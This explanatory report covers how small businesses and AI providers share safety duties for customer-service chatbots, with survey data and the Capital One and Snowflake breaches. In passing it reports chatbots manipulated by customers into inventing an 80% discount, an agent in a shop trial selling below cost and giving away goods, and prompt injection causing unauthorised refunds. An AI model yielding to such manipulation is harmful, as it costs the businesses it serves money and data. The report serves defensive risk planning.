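# Dividing safety responsibility between AI model providers and the small businesses that deploy their models

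## Who is involved when a small business deploys an AI model, and what does each party control?

A small business that puts an AI chatbot on its website builds very little of it. One company trained the model that writes the answers, another may run that model in its data centres, and a third may sell the finished chatbot. The business adds its help texts and connects its order system. Dividing safety responsibility among these parties means deciding who limits what the chatbot can do, who monitors it in use, and who acts when it fails. This matters more now that many chatbots cancel orders and issue refunds as well as answer questions, often in businesses where nobody knows much about security.

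This report uses four terms for the parties involved. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) and offers it to others. The platform provider hosts the model, or the application around it, on its cloud service. An application vendor builds a finished product on someone else's model. The small deployer is the business that uses the system under its own name. Legal writers use different terms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firms between the model provider and the business that uses the system, and calls that business the "user". It also adds a "recipient", a person who experiences the system's action but had no part in producing it.

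The example throughout is a furniture shop with twelve employees. Its website chatbot answers questions about delivery and returns, looks up orders, and issues refunds of up to $100 without human approval. The owner set it up, and nobody on the staff has security in their job description.

### What each party can see and change

No party controls all six things that affect how the shop's chatbot behaves: the model's training, the filters around the model, the written instructions it receives, the data it can reach, the actions it may take, and the logs that record all this.

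The model provider trains the model, which shapes what it refuses and whose instructions it follows when two conflict. OpenAI assigns different levels of authority to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and directs its models to follow the higher one. Anthropic has its model Claude weigh the wishes of three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API (the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model), and the end users. When a shop buys a finished chatbot, the vendor is the operator. The shop is not a separate principal, and its wishes reach the model only as text that the vendor's software passes along. Anthropic's rules of use still apply at every level, since its *Usage Policy* covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and visitors who type into a product that contains it.

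Filters can sit in several places. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, describes AI systems in three layers. The platform layer runs the model and screens its input and output text. The application layer assembles the model's input and inspects plug-ins and data connections. The usage layer covers people's accounts, access rights and behaviour. A platform filter can catch a request for something that is harmful in any setting, but it can't determine whether a $90 refund is due on a scratched table, because the returns policy and the order record are held downstream of the platform.

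Fin, a customer-service chatbot from the software company Intercom, shows how long the chain of suppliers can be. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Intercom built Fin with Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several makers, and the product has 15 to 20 subcomponents. Sher's *Intercom AI Products* also lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft's Azure among the AI suppliers and notes that a single product may mix models. Customers cannot choose among them, according to Intercom's *AI model training and fine-tuning*. They do control the help content, the guidance on how Fin behaves and the procedures it follows. Sher leaves it to the customer to test all of this before going live and to judge whether the intended use is appropriate.

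By default, OpenAI keeps records of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can have their content excluded under an arrangement called zero data retention, but they then become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. According to Sher, Intercom has such terms with all its AI suppliers. The suppliers' automatic classifiers still check prompts for forbidden content, but nobody at the model provider can read the conversation later. This protects the privacy of the shop's customers but reduces safety somewhat. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks show only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction alone. In August 2026, it was working with early customers to test an automated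 check across related interactions.

Gorgias, which sells customer-service software to online shops, tells them that OpenAI "has a zero data retention policy for API interactions". According to OpenAI's documentation, however, zero retention is an exception that requires OpenAI's approval. Gorgias may well have that approval, but a shop owner who read only Gorgias's page could easily think that zero retention is OpenAI's standard policy.

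Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in the chain fully understands how the system works. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the business knows how it will use the model, but each lacks the other's information. They give three reasons why warnings aren't passed on: companies keep what they know confidential, they haven't noticed the risk they created, or the risk arises only when parts from different companies are combined. The furniture shop could easily face the third problem, because a model that tends to give way to persistent customers does little damage until someone connects it to a refund tool. Their study, which Microsoft supported financially, is mostly about regulated firms such as banks, which have compliance departments to chase the missing information, whereas the furniture shop has only its owner.

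### Three routes to the same chatbot

How much of this lands on the shop depends on how it gets its chatbot.

The quickest way for a small business to deploy an AI model is to buy a finished product. Gorgias' *AI Agent Actions* describes the steps for a store on Shopify, a widely used online-shop service. If the shop already uses Gorgias for its support inbox, the AI uses the same connection as the human support staff, which already has permission to read customer data and change orders. The owner picks a template such as "Cancel order" and switches it on, without having to decide separately how much the AI should see.

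The remaining settings are useful. According to Gorgias' *Create an action for AI Agent*, the owner can attach optional conditions to an action, such as requiring that the order has not yet shipped. A second setting makes the chatbot ask the shopper to confirm before it acts. Gorgias turns this on automatically for irreversible steps such as cancelling an order, and an owner must acknowledge the consequences before turning it off. Confirmation protects well against misunderstandings but not against a dishonest shopper, who will simply confirm. *New AI agent actions*, from the smaller competitor Commslayer, describes refund settings for a maximum percentage, a maximum amount per refund and a daily limit, and advises shops to "test and monitor carefully".

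On the second route, the shop builds the chatbot itself on a model provider's API and takes on the work a vendor would have done. Coding agents have removed much of the need for programming skill. Amazon (2026) shows its new model Ergo writing a complete chess game, with a computer opponent, from a 31-word prompt, and an owner could request a refund chatbot in about as many words. But OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes four protections a builder can add: checks on the incoming request, on the final answer and on each tool use, and a pause for a person's approval before steps such as cancellations. Someone has to put these in the shop's code. If the owner doesn't ask for them, the coding agent may or may not add them, and an owner who cannot read code will have trouble telling whether it did.

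The third route is to run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and use without the maker's service. Capable ones are now easy to get. Amazon released Ergo as a free download on 1 December 2026. Amazon's own licence for it is generous but not open source, as KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) points out. On AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of professional work, Ergo scored 70.0, slightly above the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (69.5) and GPT-6 Astra (68.5). It did worse on Amazon's own coding test, scoring 65.4 against 85.3 for Opus 5.5, but that gap hardly matters for a furniture shop's returns desk.

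Running Ergo is harder than downloading it. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and at one byte each they fill more than a terabyte of memory. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easy self-hosting will be at first. A real shop would more likely rent servers, which would involve a platform provider again, or choose a much smaller model. Either way, the model provider has no role in daily operation. It sees no conversations and cannot cut off a customer who misuses the model, and there is a filter only if the shop or its host installs one.

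| | Finished chatbot | Built on an API | Open-weight model, self-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider; the shop can retrain |
| Filters | Model provider, platform provider, vendor | Model or platform provider; the shop can add its own | Shop |
| Instructions | Vendor, with guidance from the shop | Shop | Shop |
| Data connections | Vendor builds them, shop switches them on | Shop | Shop |
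| Refund limit | Vendor supplies the setting, shop picks the number | Shop, in its own code | Shop, in its own code |
| Logs | Mainly vendor; shop can read the answers | Model provider for a limited time; shop if its code saves them | Shop, if it saves them |

Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products, because these require the least responsibility and expertise, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science and security. Microsoft sells finished products and so has a commercial interest in this advice, but the table gives a business owner much the same reason to follow it.

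### Guardrails, monitoring and incident response

A guardrail is any measure that limits what an AI system will say, read or do. The shop's chatbot has several, and some are more reliable than others. The model's training makes it likely to decline an improper request. Gorgias also has a second AI model rate each answer and sends only those that pass a confidence threshold. This makes false answers less likely, though the company says it cannot rule out mistakes. If ordinary code enforces the $100 refund limit, a $101 refund fails whatever the model has written. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions ("never refund more than $100"), a persistent customer may get the model to exceed it.

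Monitoring means recording and checking what the system does in use, to notice misuse, attack or failure. Gorgias records every answer a shop's chatbot sends and lets the shop view it with the sources behind it. Someone at the shop then has to check these records, for example by reading a sample of conversations each week or comparing the refund total with last month's.

Suppose the owner finds on Monday that thirty refunds went out on Sunday night. Incident response then requires someone to switch off the refund action, work out which refunds were improper, fix whatever let them through, and tell the people affected. If the shop uses a finished chatbot, the owner can switch off the refund action without help but may need the vendor's records for the rest. Under zero data retention, the model provider will have no conversations to contribute.

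### Four things that can go wrong

The shop faces four main kinds of failure: a false promise to a customer, leaked order data, an unauthorised refund, and a breach at a supplier.

The best-documented cases involve false promises. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* retells one in which a customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour getting its chatbot to make up a discount and then raise it to 80 percent. The customer then placed an order of more than £8,000. The only evidence for this is a February 2026 Reddit post, so the details deserve some caution. The Air Canada case is better established. The airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. The Autopian, drawing on a CBC report, describes a BMW dealership in Toronto that backed out after its chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for a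 used car.

A chatbot can leak order data without any break-in. For example, a visitor could type in a neighbour's order number and get back the name, address and delivery date if the lookup tool doesn't check who is asking. Gorgias itself warns that without proper safeguards, a language model could reveal sensitive data or take unauthorised actions.

An unauthorised refund may result from a mistake, a customer's lie or prompt injection, which is text that someone places in a model's input to make it follow an outsider's instructions. Lying takes no technical skill. One action Gorgias offers is a free replacement for a damaged order, and as Gorgias describes it, the shopper's report of the damage is enough to trigger the offer. Many human shop assistants would also accept the shopper's word, but they would probably notice repeated claims from the same address within a week.

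The last kind of failure happens where the shop can't see it. Intercom's *Subprocessors List* names AI companies alongside firms that store data, deliver messages and generate speech. An attacker who breaks into one of them may reach the furniture shop's customers, even though the shop did nothing wrong and its owner may never have heard of the firm. Sher acknowledges that Intercom has no feature for removing personal details from a customer's message before it goes to the AI supplier, so the supplier receives whatever customers type into the chat.

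### From answering to acting

The British discount cost the shop little because the chatbot had no direct control over the shop's money. The chatbot produced a coupon code, but the checkout applied its own rules and rejected it, and the owner could cancel the order and return the deposit. A chatbot with a refund tool can issue refunds without either check unless someone adds one.

Software of this kind is an agent. OpenAI describes an agent as a model, the tools it uses to act, and instructions. Reed and colleagues add that the human sets the goal while the agent chooses the means, which makes its actions hard to predict. For example, the furniture shop's owner wants satisfied customers, and the agent can quickly satisfy a customer by paying them.

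*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The first version sold goods below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Anthropic then improved the models and the oversight and added a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices got much better. At the *Wall Street Journal*, though, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Both rounds took place in 2025, and models have improved a good deal since, so these losses are a poor guide to what a current agent would lose. The model is less likely to explain the difference between the two offices, because both used the same system. Different people were talking to it, and the furniture shop does not choose who visits its website.

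Speed adds to this, because an agent can execute thousands of steps before a person even knows about them, as the analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case observe in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026). The shop's $100 limit applies to each refund. A trick that works on the chatbot once will probably work again, and forty refunds of $100 would lose the shop $4,000 without any of them exceeding the limit. A daily cap would prevent this if either the vendor or the shop's own code provided one and the owner had set it.

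## How much security work can a small business do?

The furniture shop's owner can set a daily refund cap in a few minutes, but it is harder to know that the shop needs one and to find time for a dozen similar jobs. Official surveys provide a reasonable estimate of how many firms are in this position.

### How many small firms use AI

In the United States, fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees use AI, compared with 37% of those with at least 250, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The survey covers AI use in any business function during the previous two weeks. It is nationally representative, though the Bureau's article gives no sample size. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. About 14% of retail firms used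 AI.

The European Union's figures on AI use exclude businesses with fewer than ten employees, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). About 20% of the businesses covered used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 17.2% of small firms and 57.7% of large ones used AI. These figures go out of date quickly. In Finland, the share of all enterprises using AI rose by 17 percentage points in a year, to 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

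Other surveys give much higher figures because they count more kinds of firms or software. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) describes an EU poll that included somewhat larger "mid-cap" companies and counted software that schedules or rates staff, which may not use AI. Customer service was a leading use, at 47%, presumably of the firms that had such systems. So a chatbot like the furniture shop's is an ordinary way for a small firm to use AI, although most small firms probably do not have one yet.

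### What security capacity they have

The best figures on small firms' security come from Britain. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office, collected responses from 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. These included 1,154 "micro" firms (1 to 9 employees) and 507 "small" ones (10 to 49), so the furniture shop, with twelve employees, would count as small. The survey excluded sole traders.

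The researchers asked to speak to whoever was most responsible for cybersecurity. In micro firms, only 3% of these people had an IT job. In small firms, they were most often office managers (26%), and DSIT says very few worked in IT. Job titles are an imperfect measure of expertise, but these are consistent with security falling to someone with another job.

| Share of UK businesses with | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
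|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside cybersecurity provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Security training for staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| A formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| A review of risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

Micro firms are also less likely than large firms to require multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password. About 43% of micro firms require it for at least some systems, up from 35% a year earlier, compared with 90% of large firms. A formal incident response plan is also less common among micro firms, at 21% compared with 76% of large firms. Small firms did worse than the year before on several measures, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%.

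AI has increased security work faster than firms have taken it on. Among businesses of all sizes that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, and 31% had no plans to introduce them.

### What incidents cost

Most incidents cost small firms little or nothing. In DSIT's survey, 46% of small firms and 42% of micro firms had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, but this includes fraudulent emails that nobody fell for. Among the 680 micro and small firms that estimated the cost of their worst incident, the median was £0, and the most expensive 5% cost at least £4,000. For the 122 whose incident had a consequence such as lost money or data, the median was £560, and the most expensive 5% cost at least £14,440. Firms can report only what they detect, as DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* acknowledges, and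 a firm without monitoring detects less.

Rare cases are much worse. Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026), which draws on about 70,000 cyber insurance claims, puts the loss in the worst 2.5% of cases at more than 7% of a small or medium-sized business's revenue. For a shop with sales of $2 million, that would be more than $140,000. Claims data leave out incidents too small to claim for, so the typical incident causes a smaller loss than the typical claim.

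Small and medium-sized businesses may make up most ransomware victims because they make up most businesses. According to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*, 96% of known ransomware victims were small or medium-sized businesses. Micro and small firms alone make up about 97% of British businesses by DSIT's count. If other countries are similar, attackers choosing firms at random would produce much the same result.

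Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's finding that many attacks on small firms were opportunistic. Of the victims, 38% had their login details stolen, and 29% had unpatched flaws in devices that connect their network to the internet. Multi-factor authentication and prompt updates address these weaknesses, and a shop with a handful of accounts and one router can manage both without a specialist.

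### What the advice asks, in hours

Cyber Essentials, Britain's main official scheme for basic security, has five requirements for firms, none of them specific to AI: firewalls, secure settings, control over who can access what, protection against malware, and prompt updates.

StaySafeOnline's *AI Best Practices for Small Businesses*, a short checklist from the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance, recommends that a firm write a policy on what staff may enter into AI tools, choose business versions with better privacy terms, have a person check what the AI produces, and train employees. The advice is sensible, but it is mainly for employees who use AI at their desks. A person can check an AI-written newsletter before it goes out. If someone had to approve every chatbot answer, a shop with thirty conversations a day would need 15 hours a month at one minute per conversation, and a customer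 writing at midnight would wait until morning.

The table below therefore replaces full review with a weekly sample, and adds the refund settings and a one-page incident plan. The hours are a rough estimate for the furniture shop using a finished chatbot. Nobody has measured them, and the true figure could easily be half or double that.

| Task | Hours to set up | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| Write an AI policy and an incident plan | 4 | 0 |
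| Compare vendors' privacy and security terms | 3 | 0 |
| Set up MFA, access rights and updates | 6 | 1 |
| Set the chatbot's limits and test it | 5 | 1 |
| Train twelve employees | 7 | 1 |
| Read sample conversations, check refund totals | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** | **6** |

This comes to 97 hours over the first year. Employees would spend 18 of them in training (a half-hour session for everyone, then 15 minutes each quarter), and the owner would spend about two working weeks doing nearly all the rest.

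At £20 an hour, the first year would cost a British shop about £1,900. More than half of small firms notice no breach in a given year, and most of those that notice one lose nothing, so an owner can reasonably skip much of this work. But DSIT's figures mostly reflect phishing emails, and few of the firms surveyed would have had a chatbot that could pay out money. The shop also doesn't bear the harm to a customer whose address leaks, so the owner has less reason to prevent a leak than customers would like.

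### Knowledge, time and bargaining power

Small firms leave security work undone for different reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

Sometimes the owner doesn't know what to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes a guide for small businesses, but DSIT found that only 17% of small firms and 13% of micro firms had heard of it. One micro-business owner had asked the grandchildren for advice and found that they went "too deep". Clear instructions would help such owners, though perhaps less than hoped. Among businesses of all sizes that knew of some government guidance, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing.

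Time and money may explain part of that inaction. StaySafeOnline reports that over 40% of small business owners named 15- to 30-minute training as the tool they needed most, which suggests they think they have little time to spare. Survey results differ on whether expertise or money is scarcer. In an EU poll described by EUbusiness, similar shares cited high costs (50%) and lack of expertise (48%) as barriers to using AI. But *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports EU statistics in which 10.5% of firms with 50 to 249 employees cited lack of expertise and only 5.7% cited cost. Firms of that size have larger budgets than a furniture shop, so the poll is probably the better guide here. An owner who knows what to do but has no time needs fewer tasks, or money to pay someone else to do them.

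Bargaining power is a separate problem. DSIT's researchers interviewed someone at a medium-sized wholesale or retail firm that had bought new customer-management software without MFA. The interviewee pointed this out during the installation, but the firm adopted the software anyway. The firm's priorities played a part, since it could have bought a different product. But only the supplier could add MFA to this one, and a training course or a grant would not have changed that. A twelve-person shop has even less influence over its suppliers than this firm, which had at least 50 employees.

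Large customers have more power to demand security from their suppliers. About 41% of large businesses require suppliers to hold a security certificate, compared with 11% of businesses overall. A small shop may benefit from these demands if it buys the same product as a large retailer, but not if the better protections come only with the expensive plan. These protections matter because third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon examined across firms of all sizes.

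### What small firms do well and what they can buy

A small firm also knows its own business better than any supplier can. The furniture shop's owner knows the returns policy, the regular customers and roughly what refunds to expect in a normal week.

Limiting what a chatbot can do also takes no security expertise. One small firm in DSIT's interviews ran only one AI system, a tightly restricted website chatbot that the interviewee described as "like talking to our website." Such a chatbot can still give wrong answers, but it cannot send anyone money. For a shop that processes five refunds a week, restricting the chatbot this way may well be the best security decision available, and it saves work.

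Nearly two-thirds of small firms have an outside cybersecurity provider, and some of those DSIT interviewed valued having someone on watch outside working hours. One medium-sized construction firm had its provider search for weaknesses and fix them. The interviews recorded firms' satisfaction but didn't measure whether providers made them more secure. Medium-sized firms use outside providers most and report more breaches than small firms, but DSIT suggests that smaller firms may simply notice fewer, so comparing breach rates wouldn't show whether providers help either. A provider that looks after a shop's laptops and email may also never check the chatbot's settings unless the contract covers them.

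AI tools could save some of the hours in the table. A general-purpose assistant can draft the policy, write difficult questions to test the chatbot, and read every conversation from the past week instead of a sample. Most organisations in DSIT's interviews did not use AI for defence, and one small firm wanted AI to have something like an accountant's qualification before giving it access to the spreadsheets. Those interviews took place in October and November 2025, and AI models have become much more capable since then. However, the interviews contain no evidence on how well such tools protect a firm this small, and an assistant that reads customer conversations may add another supplier to the chain.

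### Tasks within reach and tasks beyond it

A firm without security staff can reliably do a task if an ordinary employee can complete it in a product's settings, see whether it worked, and safely leave it until the next working day. Many firms still neglect such tasks, as the figures for MFA show. Assuming a finished chatbot with suitable settings, the furniture shop can:

- decide which actions the chatbot may take, and leave refunds off if it doesn't need them;
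- set the refund limit and the daily cap;
- keep the returns policy and help texts correct;
- turn on MFA and remove the accounts of people who leave;
- read a weekly sample of conversations and compare refund totals;
- switch off an action that is going wrong, and call the vendor.

It cannot reliably:

- judge how well a model resists prompt injection, or keep up with new attacks;
- watch the chatbot at night and on Sundays;
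- check the security of its vendor's suppliers, or negotiate better terms with them;
- find security flaws in code that a coding agent wrote for it;
- keep a self-run model and its servers patched and protected;
- work out from technical records how an attacker got in and whose data leaked.

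## How does cloud computing divide security duties, and how did that division lead to breaches?

The cloud industry had to divide security work between expert suppliers and less expert customers long before businesses began deploying AI chatbots. Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software that runs in another company's data centres. Under the industry's shared responsibility model, the provider secures the service, and the customer secures what it puts there and how it configures it. This division is sensible in many ways, but two of the best-known cloud breaches, at the bank Capital One in 2019 and among customers of the data company Snowflake in 2024, came through settings that it leaves to the customer. People still dispute whether the providers should have prevented them anyway.

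### Where the line falls

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. Amazon protects the buildings, machines, network and software that run its services. The customer protects its own data and decides who may read it.

The customer's other duties depend on what it rents. Suppose the furniture shop keeps its order records in the cloud. If it rents a bare machine, it has to install the operating system's security updates, maintain any software it adds and set up the firewall. If it rents a managed platform, the provider runs the operating system, and the shop is responsible only for its own application and data. If it buys finished software, such as an online-shop service, the provider runs the application too.

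| | Rented machine | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system updates | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application code | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Accounts and access rights | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| The data itself | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The customer is responsible for accounts, access rights and data in every column. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility* also lists these, along with the devices people use to log in.

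For many "shared" tasks, each party does its own part. With multi-factor authentication, the provider keeps the login check working and the customer switches it on, according to Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017). Similarly, Amazon patches its own infrastructure, and customers patch the software they run on it. Neither company lists checking the customer's settings among the provider's duties.

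This division makes sense because Amazon can hire guards and engineers for all its customers, but it doesn't know which of the shop's employees should see the payroll. Microsoft also argues that organisations with limited resources leave security work undone when they run their own machines, and that the cloud takes over daily tasks for them. The furniture shop, for example, never has to patch a server if it buys finished software. But it still has to manage accounts and access rights, and both breaches involved failures in that work.

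The contracts divide responsibility in the same way. Amazon's standard customer agreement at the time, quoted in *Is Amazon Liable for the Capital One Hack?* (Stark, 2019), made customers responsible for "properly configuring and using the Service Offerings" and for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, unless Amazon caused the problem by breaking the agreement. Amazon promised "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content". Stark, who once ran internet enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, suggests that this promise could arguably cover safe default settings. He adds that courts sometimes strike out one-sided terms that a customer accepted with a click. Either argument would need a lawyer and probably a lawsuit, which most shops with twelve employees could not afford.

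### Capital One: a firewall with too many permissions

Capital One is one of the largest banks in the United States, and Amazon promoted it as a model cloud customer. In March 2019 an intruder copied credit card applications from the bank's storage on Amazon's cloud. The FBI agent Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, reconstructed the commands from a file that the intruder had posted online and from the bank's logs. Together with Stark's account of the technology, this gives four steps:

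1. Capital One ran a firewall, a program that filters web traffic, on a server it rented from Amazon. Because of a wrong setting, an outsider could send the firewall requests that it passed on to systems the outsider could not reach directly. Security specialists call this technique server-side request forgery (SSRF).
2. Through the firewall, the intruder reached Amazon's metadata service. This service gives a rented server temporary credentials so that its programs can use other parts of the cloud. The request seemed to come from Capital One's own server, so the service returned the credentials.
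3. The credentials belonged to a role, which is a named set of permissions. Capital One had given the firewall's role far more access than it needed, including permission to list the bank's storage folders and read the files in them.
4. The intruder used one command to list more than 700 folders and another to copy files from those that the role could open.

The Capital One theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to Krebs on Security (2019). Most of the data came from credit card applications, which included names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories. The thief also took about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. Capital One had encrypted or otherwise disguised some of the most sensitive fields, and it said more than 99% of Social Security numbers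 were safe.

Capital One's logs recorded the attack as it happened, including commands on 22 March that were unusual because the firewall's role did not normally list folders. But the bank learned of the theft only 117 days later, on 17 July, when a stranger emailed the address it keeps for reports of security problems. The logs then helped identify a suspect, a former Amazon engineer, whom the FBI arrested twelve days after the email.

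### Who was to blame?

Amazon denied any fault, saying that its cloud had "functioned as designed" and that the intruder had got in through the customer's misconfigured firewall. Capital One agreed that the weakness was in its own setup and was not specific to the cloud. Stark is suspicious of how quickly Amazon cleared itself without an independent investigation, and he notes that the two companies worked closely together. But Capital One was about to face dozens of lawsuits and had good reason to blame Amazon if it could, so its admission carries some weight.

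Later that year, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate Amazon. They argued that Google had built mandatory protection against SSRF into its cloud in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, but Amazon had not, according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. A researcher had publicly demonstrated the attack on Amazon's cloud in 2014. The senators also presented a 2018 email in which a security expert recommended that Amazon adopt its rivals' protection. The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers* reports that an Amazon official replied that the company would consider the feedback. The senators concluded that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft.

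Amazon called the letter baseless and a publicity attempt. Warren was running for president and wanted to break up large technology companies, but her motives don't affect whether Amazon's rivals had the protection. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, had given a more substantial reply in an August letter to Wyden. He said that SSRF "was not the primary factor", because an intruder with that much access could have got the data in several other ways. He added that Amazon sold a firewall that could block such attacks, and that he knew of no other "noteworthy" cases among its customers.

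Schmidt's claim about other methods is hard to test. The actual attack depended on the wrong firewall setting, the role's broad permissions and a metadata service that answered relayed requests. Changing any one of these would have stopped the attack or made it much smaller. Capital One controlled the firewall and the role, and Amazon controlled the metadata service.

The day after Schmidt's letter, prosecutors alleged that the same suspect had targeted more than 30 other organisations. This suggests that Capital One was not the only Amazon customer with settings like these. It doesn't disprove Schmidt's claim that there were no other noteworthy cases, because prosecutors had not identified the organisations or said that every theft used SSRF.

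The senators' case rests largely on how many customers each fix would have protected. Correcting the role would have protected one bank, while building protection into the metadata service would have covered every customer, including those that had never heard of SSRF. Amazon had a reason to hesitate, because a sudden mandatory change can break customers' existing software. Still, two competitors had accepted that risk, and Amazon later released a version of the service that is harder to exploit. The senators were probably right that Amazon could have prevented this attack without undue disruption, but the bank was still at fault for giving a firewall permission to read its files.

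### What the regulator and the courts decided

In August 2020 Capital One's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined the bank $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) describes problems well beyond a single firewall, finding that in about 2015 the bank had failed to set up effective risk assessment before it moved to the cloud. The bank also lacked adequate controls against data loss and did not handle security alerts effectively, according to the order. Internal auditors had missed many weaknesses, and when they did raise concerns, the board had not always held managers to account. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings. When it announced the fine, the OCC (2020) said it had given the bank credit for how it notified customers and repaired the damage. The order covers only the bank's conduct, so it doesn't show whether Amazon was also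 at fault.

Customers filed more than 60 lawsuits against Capital One and its cloud provider, Amazon, which a panel of judges combined before one court in Virginia. Both companies asked the court to throw out the whole case. In September 2020 the judge partly refused, so claims including negligence went ahead against both companies, as Mealey's (2020) reported.

The two sides settled after three years of litigation, before any court had decided how much of the responsibility, if any, was Amazon's. Capital One agreed to pay $190 million, and the deal also ended the claims against Amazon, according to MLex's *Capital One, plaintiffs suing over 2019 data breach reach $190 million settlement* (2022). Both companies continued to deny liability. By then, the plaintiffs' lawyers had gone through nearly 3 million pages of the companies' documents, and each company had asked for a ruling in its favour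 without a trial. Those requests were still undecided, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022).

### Snowflake: passwords that still worked

Companies use Snowflake's cloud service to store and analyse large amounts of data. The 2024 thefts required much less technical skill than the Capital One theft because the attackers simply logged in.

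They used customers' passwords, most of which infostealers had collected earlier. An infostealer is malicious software that copies saved passwords and other login details from an infected computer. According to the security firm Mandiant, which belongs to Google, the infected machines did not belong to Snowflake. Some of the thefts of passwords went back to 2020, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Mandiant named three reasons why the old passwords still opened the accounts:

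- the customers had not changed them;
- the accounts did not use MFA;
- the customers had not limited logins to approved network locations, such as the company's offices.

Any one of these measures would have blocked many of the logins. Customers could have taken all of them, and the shared responsibility model made it their job to do so. Snowflake said that its own platform had not been compromised and that its clients were responsible for controls such as MFA, according to teiss' *Judicial panel transfers Snowflake data breach cases to District of Montana*. Mandiant, quoted by the Thai government agency ETDA, found no sign of a break-in at Snowflake itself and traced every incident it handled to stolen customer credentials, which supports Snowflake's claim about its platform.

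Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that their data might be at risk. The notifications did not confirm thefts, but news reports often give 165 as the number of victims, and SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* describes all the organisations as affected. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* is more accurate. The known victims included AT&T, Ticketmaster, the Neiman Marcus department stores and the Los Angeles school district. The lawsuits allege that the thieves took personal information about more than 500 million people.

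Snowflake, and not only its customers, might have been able to prevent some of these breaches. Mandiant and Snowflake found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had login details that had already been exposed. A customer could have searched for its own leaked passwords, but Snowflake could have run one search for all its customers and forced a change wherever it found a match. That search would have missed passwords that thieves had kept to themselves, but it might have caught many of the others.

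The campaign was hard to recognise from inside one company because each victim could see only strange logins to its own account. Identifying a single campaign required a view across many customers. The earliest sign of it dates from 14 April 2024. Five days later, Mandiant began to investigate stolen data from a database it could not yet identify. By 14 May it had found several affected Snowflake customers, and on 22 May Mandiant and Snowflake contacted law enforcement.

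Snowflake said in June that it was "developing a plan to require" MFA. So the company could change what it required of customers, even though the rule made customers responsible for MFA.

### Snowflake and its customers in court

The victims' customers and employees sued both Snowflake and the companies that had stored data with it. In October 2024, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges, sent the cases to a single court in Montana. Snowflake had objected that these were separate breaches with different causes at different clients. The panel disagreed, partly because all the plaintiffs alleged that Snowflake works under a "shared responsibility" model and is jointly responsible with its clients (*Transfer Order*, 2024). Snowflake uses that model to argue that MFA was its clients' task, while the plaintiffs use it to argue that Snowflake had duties too.

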